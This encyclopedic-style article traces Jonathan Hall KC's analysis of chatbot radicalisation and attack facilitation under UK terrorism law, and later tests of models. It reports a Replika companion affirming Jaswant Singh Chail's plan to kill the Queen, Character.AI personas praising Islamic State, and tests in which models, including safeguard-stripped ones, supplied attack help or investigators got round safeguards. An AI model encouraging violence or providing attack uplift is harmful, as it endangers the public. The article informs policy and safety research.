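# Jonathan Hall KC and the UK debate on chatbots, terrorism and new offences

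## The reviewer, the law on terrorist speech and the first chatbot tests, 2023 to January 2024

Jonathan Hall KC is a British barrister who served as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026. From 2023 he argued in public that chatbots, AI systems that hold a conversation in ordinary language, could become a problem for terrorism law. The debate that followed concerns both chatbot radicalisation, in which conversation with an AI system draws a person towards terrorism, and attack facilitation, the use of an AI system to help plan or prepare an attack. Hall's first interventions were mostly about radicalisation and the related legal question of who has committed the crime if a machine produces words that could send a human speaker to prison.

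### The office and its limits

The Home Secretary must by law appoint a reviewer to report at least once a year on how the main terrorism statutes work. The Home Secretary must then lay each report before Parliament. The website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation describes the post as part-time and held by a practising barrister for three years at a time, with complete independence from government and clearance to see secret material. The reviewer cannot investigate individual complaints, provide redress or change the law. Ministers must publish his reports but can reject his recommendations, and only Parliament can create an offence. The chatbot argument first reached most people through a newspaper article he wrote, which did not have to go before Parliament.

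Hall relies on influence. According to the history published by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, when the government set up annual reviews in 1984, a minister told the House of Lords that the reviewer's reputation should "lend authority to his conclusions", since some of the information behind them would stay secret. David Anderson (2014), who held the post from 2011 to 2017, warned that anyone expecting the reviewer to torment the government, or to defend it, would be disappointed. The reviewer's recommendations sometimes become law. For example, a report by Hall in May 2025 on threats from foreign states led to a new power in an Act of 2026.

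### Eight offences

British terrorism law punishes violence and also some uses of words and images, which Hall calls "documentary offences". Two are in the Terrorism Act 2006. The other three are in the Terrorism Act 2000 and protect the ban on proscribed organisations, the groups the government has outlawed under that Act.

- Section 1 of the 2006 Act forbids publishing a statement that a reasonable person would probably take as encouraging members of the public towards terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it.
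- Section 2 of the 2006 Act forbids distributing, selling, lending or otherwise passing on a publication that encourages terrorism or is meant to be useful to terrorists, again with intention or recklessness.
- Section 12(1) of the 2000 Act forbids inviting support for a proscribed organisation, where the support goes beyond money or property.
- Section 12(1A) of the 2000 Act forbids expressing an opinion or belief that supports a proscribed organisation, while reckless as to whether the audience will be encouraged to support it too.
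- Section 13 of the 2000 Act forbids wearing or displaying an article in public, or publishing an image of one, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of belonging to or supporting a proscribed organisation.

Three further offences deal with attacks and the means of carrying them out.

- Section 5 of the 2006 Act forbids any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism by someone who intends to commit one or to help another person do so.
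- Section 57 of the 2000 Act, which the CPS (the Crown Prosecution Service) lists as possession of an article for terrorist purposes, forbids having a thing in circumstances that give reasonable suspicion of such a purpose.
- Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 forbids collecting, possessing or viewing online information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist.

Preparing an attack carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, encouraging terrorism 15 years, and the section 13 offence six months. Sections 1 and 2 of the 2006 Act apply whether or not the words actually encouraged anyone.

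These offences are difficult to apply to chatbots because each is committed by a person, and most require the prosecution to prove something about that person's state of mind. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of R v ABJ ; R v BDN* (2026) shows how much the prosecution may have to prove. To convict under section 12(1A), a jury must be sure that the speaker knew the opinion supported the organisation, intended the words to reach the listener, saw a risk that the listener would be encouraged to support it, and took that risk unreasonably. Courts have no settled way of applying these tests to a language model, so they must look for a person responsible for its words.

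### Chail and Sarai

The British debate already had a real case to consider. Shortly after 8am on Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old in a metal mask, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was holding a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off and said he was there to kill the Queen.

The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describe the preceding events in detail. Chail said that he wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had combined this grievance with a private fantasy based on Star Wars, in which he was a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus. On 2 December 2021 he joined Replika, an app for creating and talking to artificial companions, and made one named Sarai. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to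 assassinate the Queen.

The judge did not quote the reply to that message. The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, gives it as "That's very wise", followed by a smile emoji and a compliment on how well trained Chail was. When he asked whether he would really be able to do it, Sarai answered, "Yes. Yes, you will." On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

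Other replies conflicted with these. When Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him that it would never let him die, but also agreed that the two of them would be united in death. When he challenged it about whether its love was only programming, it replied that it was "a robot through and through"; the next day it told him that their love was real. The replies are consistently affectionate but otherwise mostly inconsistent, whereas a human recruiter would have kept to his purpose better.

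Three psychiatrists gave evidence. They disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but their views on the chatbot were closer. Dr Brown, who was treating him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal young man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, rejected the diagnosis of psychosis and believed Chail always knew he was dealing with an AI. But he also thought its supportive programming might have served to "bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions.

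Hilliard made no finding on how far Sarai had influenced Chail. He treated the conversations chiefly as evidence of Chail's state of mind. Chail believed he was talking through the app to an angel whom he would join after death, and this delusion helped persuade the judge that he had become psychotic by Christmas Day. But the judge also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Chail had conceived the plan early in 2021, and that spring he applied for police and military jobs, in part to get near the Royal Family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he created Sarai.

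Accounts of the case often blame the chatbot for drawing Chail into the plot. The ICCT describes a lonely young man "nudged down the path of radicalization" by a manipulative confidante. The court record supports a weaker claim, that the chatbot may have strengthened a plan already well advanced. The evidence also links the chatbot to his surrender. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

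On 5 October 2023 Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, under an order that kept him at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison. Chail had pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. These are not terrorism offences, and they did not concern what Sarai said to him.

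### Warnings to the developers

Hall had begun to speak about chatbots some months before the sentence. RUSI's *AI chatbots could be 'easily be programmed' to groom young men* (2023) dates one warning, in the Daily Mail, to 8 April 2023. Harrison Dupré, in *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists*, quotes Hall as finding it "entirely conceivable" that people would program chatbots to spread violent extremism, or even that chatbots would "decide" to do so. In either case, he said, "the AI groomer will go scot-free", because the criminal law does not extend to robots. The idea that chatbots might decide for themselves was speculation, but his legal point does not depend on it. In his view, the law already works unreliably when a human and a machine share responsibility, as when somebody deliberately sets up a chatbot to preach violence.

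Raffaello Pantucci, a terrorism specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, said in the same newspaper that a system like ChatGPT could be a "perfect foil" for a would-be lone attacker who was afraid of talking to other people. But he found it difficult to blame the company, because he was not sure that the developers could control the system. Hall soon took a sterner view of developers' responsibility.

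Hall told the Guardian that developers should give up their "tech utopian" outlook and design with terrorists in mind, as Harley (2023) reported on 5 June in *AI poses security threat, says UK counter terrorism advisor*. He said they had to "hardwire the defences" against the misuse they could already foresee. He wanted to know how many people the companies employed on this work, and he thought new legislation might be needed. He worried that people immersed in conversation with a machine were suggestible, while "the computer is off the hook".

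Harley presented the warning alongside figures showing that under-18s made up 13 per cent of terrorism arrests in Britain in 2021, up from 8 per cent the year before. The increase came before ChatGPT was released, so it cannot be evidence about chatbots of that kind. But it does explain why a reviewer who had just promised to concentrate on online terrorism would worry about isolated teenagers turning to chatbots for company.

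### The Character.AI experiment

Hall then tried the technology himself on Character.AI, a website where users write a short description of a character and the site's language model plays the part, for them or for anyone else who opens the conversation. Posing as an ordinary member of the public, he talked to several characters that seemed to imitate militant and extremist groups.

The chatbot that drew most attention was called Abu Mohammad al-Adna. DailyAI's *New laws required for AI-related terrorism, says UK government advisor* (2024) reports that its profile described it as a "senior leader of Islamic State". It tried to recruit Hall and glorified the group. According to the BBC's *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*, it also professed "total dedication and devotion" to Islamic State, a proscribed organisation in Britain. Another user of the site had created it. Hall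 thought the characters he met were made for shock value, experimentation and possibly satire, and he did not assume that this user was a terrorist. He also made his own Osama bin Laden chatbot, which showed "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism and was soon deleted.

He also read the site's terms, which prohibited users from submitting content that promoted terrorism or violent extremism but, as he interpreted them, did not cover what the bots produced. If he was right, the terms had the same gap as the criminal law, because both applied to human authors and not to text generated by a chatbot.

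This was a limited experiment. The press accounts mention "several" bots but include no count of conversations, no full transcripts and no comparison with other services. Hall chose characters whose labels made clear what they were, and he wrote the other half of each exchange. A character labelled as an Islamic State leader was working as designed when it talked like one. Kye Allen, writing in December 2025 for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, called the test "crude but telling", which seems fair.

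Hall showed that an ordinary visitor could find a recruiting persona on a popular site, or make one, and that the safeguards did not stop it from praising a banned group. He did not show how often people met such personas by accident, or whether a real user would believe one or do anything as a result. As a middle-aged lawyer looking for a legal problem, he could not stand in for the lonely 19-year-old in the Chail case, and later research on companion chatbots had to use other methods to study the effect on users.

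### The Telegraph article

Hall published the results in the Telegraph at the start of January 2024, along with an argument based on existing law. "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences," he wrote, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. Al-Adna's praise of Islamic State would look like an offence if a person had typed it and sent it to a stranger. Because no person had, Hall concluded that there was no crime.

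Hall then argued that it is hard to find a human who could in law be responsible for the chatbot's statements. The user who created al-Adna was anonymous and had supplied a name and a description, perhaps as a joke. The company ran the model but did not choose the words. The person at the keyboard was the target of the recruitment. Each contributed something, but none obviously published the encouragement with the state of mind that the offences require. Hall claimed only that finding a responsible person was difficult, which was more cautious than his "scot-free" of the previous April. He did not work through the offences one by one until July 2025.

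The Online Safety Act 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, requires online services to deal with illegal and harmful content. Hall called it laudable but "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI". Silicon UK's *Terrorism Tsar Warns Of AI Chatbot Radicalisation Risk* explains that he thought the Act did not allow for material that chatbots generate themselves, as opposed to "pre-scripted responses" under human control. One can ask who wrote the lines that an older kind of bot repeats, but a language model composes a new reply each time.

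Hall's proposals were a little less clear than the headlines suggested. The BBC reported him as saying that new legislation should hold both the creators of chatbots and the websites that host them responsible. Hall himself put it conditionally, writing that new laws would be needed "if malicious or misguided individuals persist in training terrorist chatbots". He also wrote that the law must be capable of "reaching behind the curtain to the big tech platforms", though only "in the worst cases". In January 2024 he was suggesting a general direction for the law, and he offered no draft offence and did not explain what a platform would have to know to be guilty.

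### First replies

The Conservative government did not take up the invitation to legislate. The Home Office told the BBC that it was alert to the "significant national security and public safety risks" of AI and would work across government and with technology companies. In 2023 ministers had also announced £100 million for an AI Safety Institute. A government report of October 2023 had warned that by 2025 people might use generative AI to gather knowledge for attacks, including chemical and biological ones. That warning was about help with carrying out attacks, not the persuasion Hall had been writing about. Labour, then in opposition, went further than the government and said that in power it would make it an offence to train AI to incite violence or radicalise the vulnerable.

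Character.AI called Hall's findings unfortunate and said they did not reflect the platform it was trying to build. It said its terms forbade hate speech and extremism, and its products should never produce responses that encourage users to harm others. It added that its training favoured safe answers and that users could flag bad content. This did not fully answer Hall's point that the terms bound users but not the bots. Flagging is also a weak safeguard here, because a user who seeks out a chatbot playing an Islamic State commander and likes what it says is unlikely to report it.

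The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, gave Hall the warmest support. It saw a "clear need for legislation to keep up" and agreed that the Online Safety Act was built mainly for social media. But it too made its call for a new law conditional, saying the government should urgently consider one if AI companies could not show that they had invested enough in safety. It had also found in its own monitoring that extremist organisations were making only "relatively limited" use of generative AI at that point.

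In The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism*, Gareth Mott, who researched cyber security at RUSI, suspected that few people would use chatbots to radicalise themselves, although he accepted that it was already happening. He argued that chatbots are meant to give users what they want, that a determined person can probably push one into extremist talk, and that this "tells us more about the individual" than about the system. People radicalised themselves with pamphlets and friends long before chatbots existed, he said, and he thought the criminal law should concentrate on the user.

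The Chail case gives Mott's argument some support, since Chail built his own companion and brought his plan to it. The argument fits Character.AI less well. Mott was talking mainly about general systems such as ChatGPT, whose guardrails a user has to work to get round. On Character.AI, a stranger had already built al-Adna to play a recruiter, and Hall did not have to get round any guardrails to talk to it. And if the fear is that a chatbot makes a harmless person dangerous, prosecuting the user means waiting until the harm is done and then punishing the person the chatbot influenced.

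## The 2025 report: what terrorism law covers and the offence Hall proposed

Hall spent much of 2024 studying generative AI, which produces new text, images and sound. He set out his thinking in a speech in London on 22 October 2024, reproduced in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024). His detailed legal analysis followed on 15 July 2025, in a long annex to *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025).

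The speech compared two older technologies, cars and the internet. Terrorists use cars to kill people, as on Westminster Bridge in 2017, yet nobody panics about cars. Hall put this down to driving tests, safety standards and traffic law, which make the risk tolerable. The internet has no comparable set of safeguards. Police had arrested 42 children for terrorism in the previous year, and Hall was confident that every case had some connection with what the child had encountered online.

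He expected generative AI to resemble both. The few companies that can afford to build large models are rather like car makers, and they accept the need for product safety. Below them are smaller firms competing for customers, and then the billions of end users who type the prompts. He feared a repeat of the early internet at these two levels. His example was his own Osama bin Laden chatbot, which had been very easy to make. He suspected that "no amount of upstream regulation" could have stopped him, upstream meaning everyone who trains, adapts, hosts or supplies a model before it reaches the end user.

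Both the speech and the annex sort the possible harms into seven categories: faster production of propaganda, new forms of propaganda, chatbot radicalisation, attack facilitation, new methods of attack, evasion of content moderation, and the slow damage disinformation does to a society. Hall left out AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Chatbot radicalisation concerned him most because laws on terrorist speech assume a human speaker. He told his audience he was relying on an "as yet unproven assumption" that terrorist words and images cause terrorist violence, although he thought the attacks inspired by footage of the Christchurch shootings supported it.

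### The wicked child

In the annex, Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child", capable of harm but too young to be responsible for it. Finding a person who is guilty means looking at what shaped the AI, and a great many people contributed to that.

Hall rules out most candidates for criminal liability. He considers firms that supply computing power too remote from any eventual attack. The same goes for makers of general-purpose models, even careless makers, as it does for knife manufacturers. He also thinks blame is too diffuse for the criminal law when it is spread across a crowd, such as the internet users who taught Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot, to make racist statements in 2016. That leaves people who, for a terrorist purpose, supply data chosen to give a model terrorist leanings, train a model to produce terrorist content, or remove a model's safeguards.

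A hypothetical case shows how far existing law covers such people. Adam, who lives in Leeds, builds a chatbot called the Captain, which speaks as a commander of a proscribed organisation. Ben, who does not know Adam, finds the chatbot online and starts talking to it.

### The Captain in private

At first, only Ben sees the Captain's messages, which praise the group night after night and urge him to support it. Hall calls this a closed loop. He finds that Ben commits none of the documentary offences, however inflammatory his prompts, because urging a machine to commit terrorism is not a crime and the conversation reaches no other person. Ben would break terrorism law only if he began to prepare an attack or acquired instructions for one.

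Adam also escapes liability, largely because Ben has committed no offence. The model composed the words, and Adam could not have known exactly what they would be, so he is hard to treat as their speaker. The obvious alternative is to charge him under section 44 or 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which forbid acts capable of encouraging or assisting a crime. Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist, while section 45 requires only a belief that the crime will happen and that the act will help. Neither section requires anyone to go on to commit the crime, but the conduct encouraged or assisted must be criminal, and Ben's private chat is not. Adam therefore escapes liability even if he built the Captain solely to radicalise lonely young men.

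A human recruiter would be at greater risk of prosecution. Inviting support for a proscribed organisation is an offence under section 12 even if nothing is published, so a man who spent his evenings urging Ben to support the group could be prosecuted. But the section 1 offence of encouraging terrorism covers only statements to the public, so private encouragement between two humans can fall outside it too. Part of the gap therefore exists because Parliament left some private conversation between people outside the offence. Hall thought that extending it to private communications would have "far-reaching and not necessarily desirable consequences".

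### The Captain in public

Adam now connects the bot to a public channel, where it answers Ben's prompts in front of several hundred people. Because the bot posts directly, the prosecution must show what Ben had in mind before the bot generated the words. The case would be simple if Ben had copied a speech out of his private chat and posted it himself, because he would have adopted the words as his own.

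Hall thinks this is impossible under sections 1 and 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 without proof that Ben could predict the output, and he sees formidable difficulties under section 12 as well. Section 13, on images, is more promising because reasonable suspicion is enough. Hall gives the example of a user who professes his love for Hamas and asks a chatbot for the group's flag to show his online friends.

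This seems too generous to Ben. The offences in sections 1 and 2 can both be committed recklessly, and a man who asks a self-declared terrorist commander to tell the channel's members why they should take up arms has a fair idea of what it will say. The gist of a language model's answer is often predictable even though the wording is not, especially when someone has built the model to play a single part. Hall's own flag example depends on this predictability.

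The Serious Crime Act is now relevant to Adam because there is an offence that Ben might commit. If Adam intended to help Ben encourage terrorism, section 44 could apply. If he only believed that Ben would do so, he could not be prosecuted under section 45, because Schedule 3 to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* (2007) excludes encouraging terrorism and disseminating terrorist publications from that section. These offences already punish conduct far short of an attack, and helping someone to commit them is even further removed from one. Yet the same reasoning applies to the section 12 and 13 offences, which Parliament did not exclude. Adam's guilt could therefore depend on whether he expected the Captain to praise an attack or a group.

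The 2007 Act is also harder to apply when a third party hosts the model. It can apply to someone who gives the program directly to Ben with the necessary intention. But if Adam only trains the model, he is liable only if he arranged for the host to do the assisting, which will seldom be true. The prosecution would also have to prove that he had in mind the small class of statements that terrorism law forbids, which often excludes pictures of atrocities and branded propaganda. Hall considers this "insuperably difficult" to prove for chatbots, and he would like Parliament to replace the Act, which prosecutors rarely use, with something simpler.

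Adam might have made the Captain as a joke and learned only later how people were using it. English law sometimes requires people to deal with dangers they have created. In the leading case, the danger was a fire started by a dropped cigarette. If Adam had such a duty, failing to act could count as assistance under the 2007 Act. Hall thinks it highly doubtful that the duty would apply, because he knows of no precedent in which the supposed danger was helping other people produce speech. Nobody expects a company that sells a word processor to stop its customers from writing terrorist pamphlets.

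### The Captain as instructor

Suppose instead that the Captain explains how to drive a vehicle into pedestrians on a bridge. If Ben asks because he intends to carry out such an attack, he commits the section 5 offence of preparing an act of terrorism, and his laptop becomes an article held for a terrorist purpose under section 57. If he doesn't intend an attack but keeps the answer, section 58 can still apply, because the information is by its nature useful to a terrorist. It does not matter who wrote the answer or whether anyone could have predicted its wording.

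If Adam built the bot to help attackers, he also commits the section 5 offence and the offences of providing weapons or terrorist training. Even if the prosecution cannot prove his purpose, Hall sees no reason why a model specially adapted to give attack instructions should not itself count as useful information under section 58. The courts already treat an electronic key to such material as useful information. But the maker of a general-purpose assistant commits no offence merely because someone could misuse it.

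Most people, however, use models over the internet and hold no copy, so it may be hard to prove that Ben possesses the model itself. Hall also expects section 58 prosecutions to decline, because somebody who can question a chatbot has less reason to keep a bomb-making manual on a hard drive.

Under the training offence, it is a crime to receive training in terrorist methods with the intention of using it. If Ben learns from the Captain, Adam has in effect trained him. But Hall, drawing on the legal scholar Clive Walker, doubts that the offence applies if Ben learns the same things from a general-purpose assistant, because no other person has trained him. This hardly matters in practice, because a man who teaches himself to carry out an attack, and intends to do so, is already guilty of preparation under section 5. Hall's overall conclusion was that terrorism law covers attack facilitation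 "generously", and the invented case supports it.

### A law against tools

Hall needed an offence that would cover the maker of the private Captain without requiring any proof about Ben, and he found a model in the law on hacking. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article intending it to be used in certain computer crimes. A hacker who writes a malicious program with that intention is guilty even if he shows it to nobody. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used in this way, or to obtain one in order to use it or supply it for such a crime. An "article" includes a program or data, and the maximum sentence is two years.

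Parliament could not simply copy this for chatbots. The hacking offence concerns tools for committing another crime, and in a closed loop there is no other crime. A chatbot offence would have to define the tool by the words it was meant to generate. Hall considered an offence of making, supplying, possessing or accessing an AI system with the intention that it produce statements that encourage terrorism or support a proscribed organisation. He rejected this as too broad. It would cover a satirist experimenting with a mock jihadist, because it would depend on the words generated and not on their likely effect. It might also cover the creator of any popular general-purpose model. English law can treat a virtually certain result as an intended one, and a company with millions of users can be virtually certain that a few of them will generate terrorist content.

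Hall thought it more acceptable to limit the offence to programs specially designed for terrorist content, but he foresaw "immense difficulties" of proof. Adam can say that the Captain is a character in a war game, and a short persona description might not show that he wanted statements that encourage attacks rather than statements that express admiration for the attackers.

Hall therefore favoured an offence of making a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. Hatred is a broader category than terrorism, so it ought to be easier to prove that a program was designed for it, and he thought that hatred of Jews, Muslims, Black people and gay people probably lay behind most terrorist propaganda. He also wanted to reserve the terrorist label, with its tougher release rules and extra supervision, for people who need special management. He had taken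 a similar approach in March 2025, when his *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (Hall, 2025) advised against widening the definition of terrorism and suggested a separate offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive.

The annual report is inconsistent about what the hatred offence would cover. The executive summary mentions only race hatred, the formal recommendation includes race and religion, and the annex adds sexuality. The formal recommendation also covers possession, although section 3A does not punish possession alone. The recommendation is that the government "consider" legislating, and it includes no draft.

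Parliament has since created a similar offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse images. Adapting, possessing or supplying such a model carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, and ministers can allow approved organisations to hold such models for testing. These limits answer some of Hall's worry about scope, but his problem of proof remains. Abuse images are illegal in themselves, so training a model on a large collection of them leaves little doubt about its purpose, whereas whether praise for a militant group is illegal depends on who says it, to whom and with what intention.

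### Would the offence catch the bots he tested?

The offence Hall proposed would probably not cover al-Adna, the Islamic State recruiter on Character.AI. The published accounts describe no attempt by the bot to make Hall hate a race or a religion. A longer conversation might have included one, given Islamic State's ideology, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the creator designed the bot for that purpose and not for shock or satire. The offence would probably not cover Hall's bin Laden bot either, since he made it to see whether he could, or Sarai, the chatbot in the Chail case, which was a virtual girlfriend.

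The offence would be narrower still if it borrowed the terms of existing hatred law. Under the *Public Order Act 1986*, stirring up religious hatred requires threatening words or material and an intention to stir up hatred, although the test for racial hatred is less strict. Section 29J of the Act also protects ridicule, insult and abuse of religions. A chatbot that recruits in a friendly way and threatens nobody would stay within the law. So would one devoted to a cause unconnected with race, religion or sexuality. Hall describes such cases elsewhere in the report, including an anarchist's bomb-making manual and a plot against 5G masts.

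According to Computer Weekly, Hall acknowledged that it would also be difficult to prove that a program was designed to stir up hatred. In the annex he says this only of terrorist design, but the objection is a good one. The offence would work best against somebody who trained a model on neo-Nazi material and advertised it as such. It would be worth having for that purpose, but such a model is a different kind of program from the recruiting characters that started the debate.

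### Whether to legislate at all

Hall gave more space to the case against new terrorism offences than to the case for them. Generative AI might be one more technology that terrorists exploit, like vans, and the absence of AI-enabled attacks could suggest that people were overreacting. Many makers of AI tools live overseas, beyond the reach of British police. The prospect of a terrorism charge could drive programmers out of the country and hinder innovation.

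Hall took free expression and remoteness particularly seriously. There is a great deal of harmful material online, but little terrorism results from it. The law also does not generally hold speakers responsible for what their audience does. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park in 2017, had been obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, but the BBC had no legal duty to foresee his reaction. Hall accepted that machine-made text might have less intrinsic value than human speech, but pointed out that it can help people with poor literacy deal with officials.

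Hall's main reply was that the internet changed terrorism, but Parliament passed the Online Safety Act only many years after the harm had become apparent. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Parliament was slow to act on harms that people could already see, whereas Hall was asking it to prepare for one that had barely appeared.

Hall had a better argument about regulation. The Online Safety Act defines "terrorism content" by reference to terrorism offences, so if a chatbot's words do not amount to an offence, a platform's duties over terrorism content may not apply to them, which leaves a gap in the regulator's powers. The offence he preferred, stirring up hatred, would not obviously close that gap, because it would sit outside terrorism law and so would not by itself widen the definition of terrorism content.

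Hall found that existing law would rarely if ever allow the prosecution of someone who trained or distributed a radicalising chatbot, but that there was "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem". He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and Chail's was the only case he knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan. His conclusions were much less urgent than the coverage of January 2024, when TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation* carried a call for safeguards "as a matter of urgency".

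Hall's call for new laws in 2024 had been conditional, so this was not quite a reversal. His view of technology companies had changed more. In 2024 he had wanted the law to reach them in the worst cases, but by 2025 he thought that making a general-purpose model available was too remote for terrorism liability and might be a matter for online safety duties instead. He left open what to do about people who share models specially designed to generate terrorist content.

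Hall still saw some benefit in getting "ahead of the curve", because the internet had revealed many isolated people, including children, who might be especially vulnerable to one-to-one persuasion by a machine. His evidence for this was mostly indirect. For example, one experiment in his footnotes found that a chatbot had improved people's attitudes to Covid vaccines, which is very different from recruiting them to a terrorist group.

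## What researchers and later cases showed about the danger, 2025 and 2026

Hall's statement that he knew of no attack plan discussed with a chatbot except Chail's was out of date by the time his report came out in July 2025. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025), written for GNET, examined Hall's evidence and listed five cases from 2025 in which extremists had consulted generative AI while planning violence: the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a mass stabbing at a Finnish school, a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers.

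The Las Vegas bombing took place on New Year's Day 2025, and the attacks in Palm Springs and Finland followed in May. Hall usually delivered his drafts in November, so he had probably written the sentence before all three attacks, although Allen says it is unclear exactly when he wrote it. He was wrong by only a few months, which does little to discredit him.

The 2025 cases also differ from Chail's, in which Sarai told him that his plan was wise. As Allen describes them, people used AI for help with practical parts of planning, including developing explosive devices. Hall's remark about discussing an attack plan covers both kinds of case, but the gap he had found in the law concerned persuasion. The five cases therefore mean that his facts need correcting, but they add little to the argument for a new offence.

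### What the chatbot did in each case

The number of known cases kept growing. In October 2026 ICCT, the Hague research centre, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It analysed twelve violent plots in detail and deliberately excluded the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a worldwide tracker that covers mass violence as well as terrorism. The tracker lists more than 30 public cases, which the organisation links to more than 70 deaths.

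These totals are hard to interpret without knowing what the chatbot contributed. It may have encouraged the attacker, as Sarai did. It may have supplied information, as seems to have happened in most of the later cases. For example, McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Or the chatbot may have been just one of the things the attacker used. In a Montreal case that ICCT describes, police arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning". The details are still secret, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the AI mattered.

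Chatbots are also becoming an ordinary way to look things up. More attackers will have used one each year even if it makes no difference to any of them, just as nearly all of them now use a search engine. A rising count is therefore good evidence that more attackers are using chatbots, but not that chatbots affect what they do.

None of Allen's five cases is British, but that is weak evidence that the danger is lower in Britain. *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 account of its research in the journal CTC Sentinel, calls arrests and prosecutions that cite an AI model "a lagging indicator", because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to a charge. British charges would also be a poor guide to chatbot use. Somebody who took attack instructions from a chatbot would face the same charge, under section 5 or section 58, as somebody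 who took them from a website, so only the evidence would show that a chatbot was used.

### The tests of 2026

Several organisations tested the models themselves. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced the first results of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, specifically about terrorism. The researchers put almost 2,500 requests, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 models. Twenty-three were open-weight, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download and run them, and four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer.

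About a third of the responses (32 per cent, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help that a web search would not easily find. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of responses. In another 15 per cent they began with a refusal but then supplied the material anyway. They turned down about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other categories of weapon. Two of the models in the sample were versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

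Tech Against Terrorism describes these figures as a conservative floor. Each request was a single question in English, with no follow-up, and the pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. Those limits support that description, but the average gives a little-used model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users, so it does not measure the chance that a typical would-be attacker gets help. Results also varied considerably between models, and Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

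In a larger test that autumn, Tech Against Terrorism rated more than 130 models and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The standard was strict. A model could refuse hundreds of requests and still fail if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. A score below 90 out of 100 was also a fail.

The sources also differ on which models the figure describes. CBS News applies it to AI models in general. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish agency report based on the CBS story, applies it to models stripped of their safeguards and says that the original versions refused such requests. One of Meta's models fell from 97 points to about 3 after its safeguards were removed. If the Turkish version is right, the test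 mostly shows what happens when somebody tampers with a downloadable model, which is a serious problem but a different one from a popular chatbot helping anyone who asks.

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses.

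The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, checked whether chatbots' answers were usable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. All four produced feasible information for either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards intervened at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got round them every time. They then verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

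This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because a confident answer may be nonsense, and GAO found that the answers it received were not. But GAO said that the information "wasn't new", and that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The testers were official investigators with time and a method, and GAO warned that the speed could vary with the user's experience.

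### Whether the answers help an attacker

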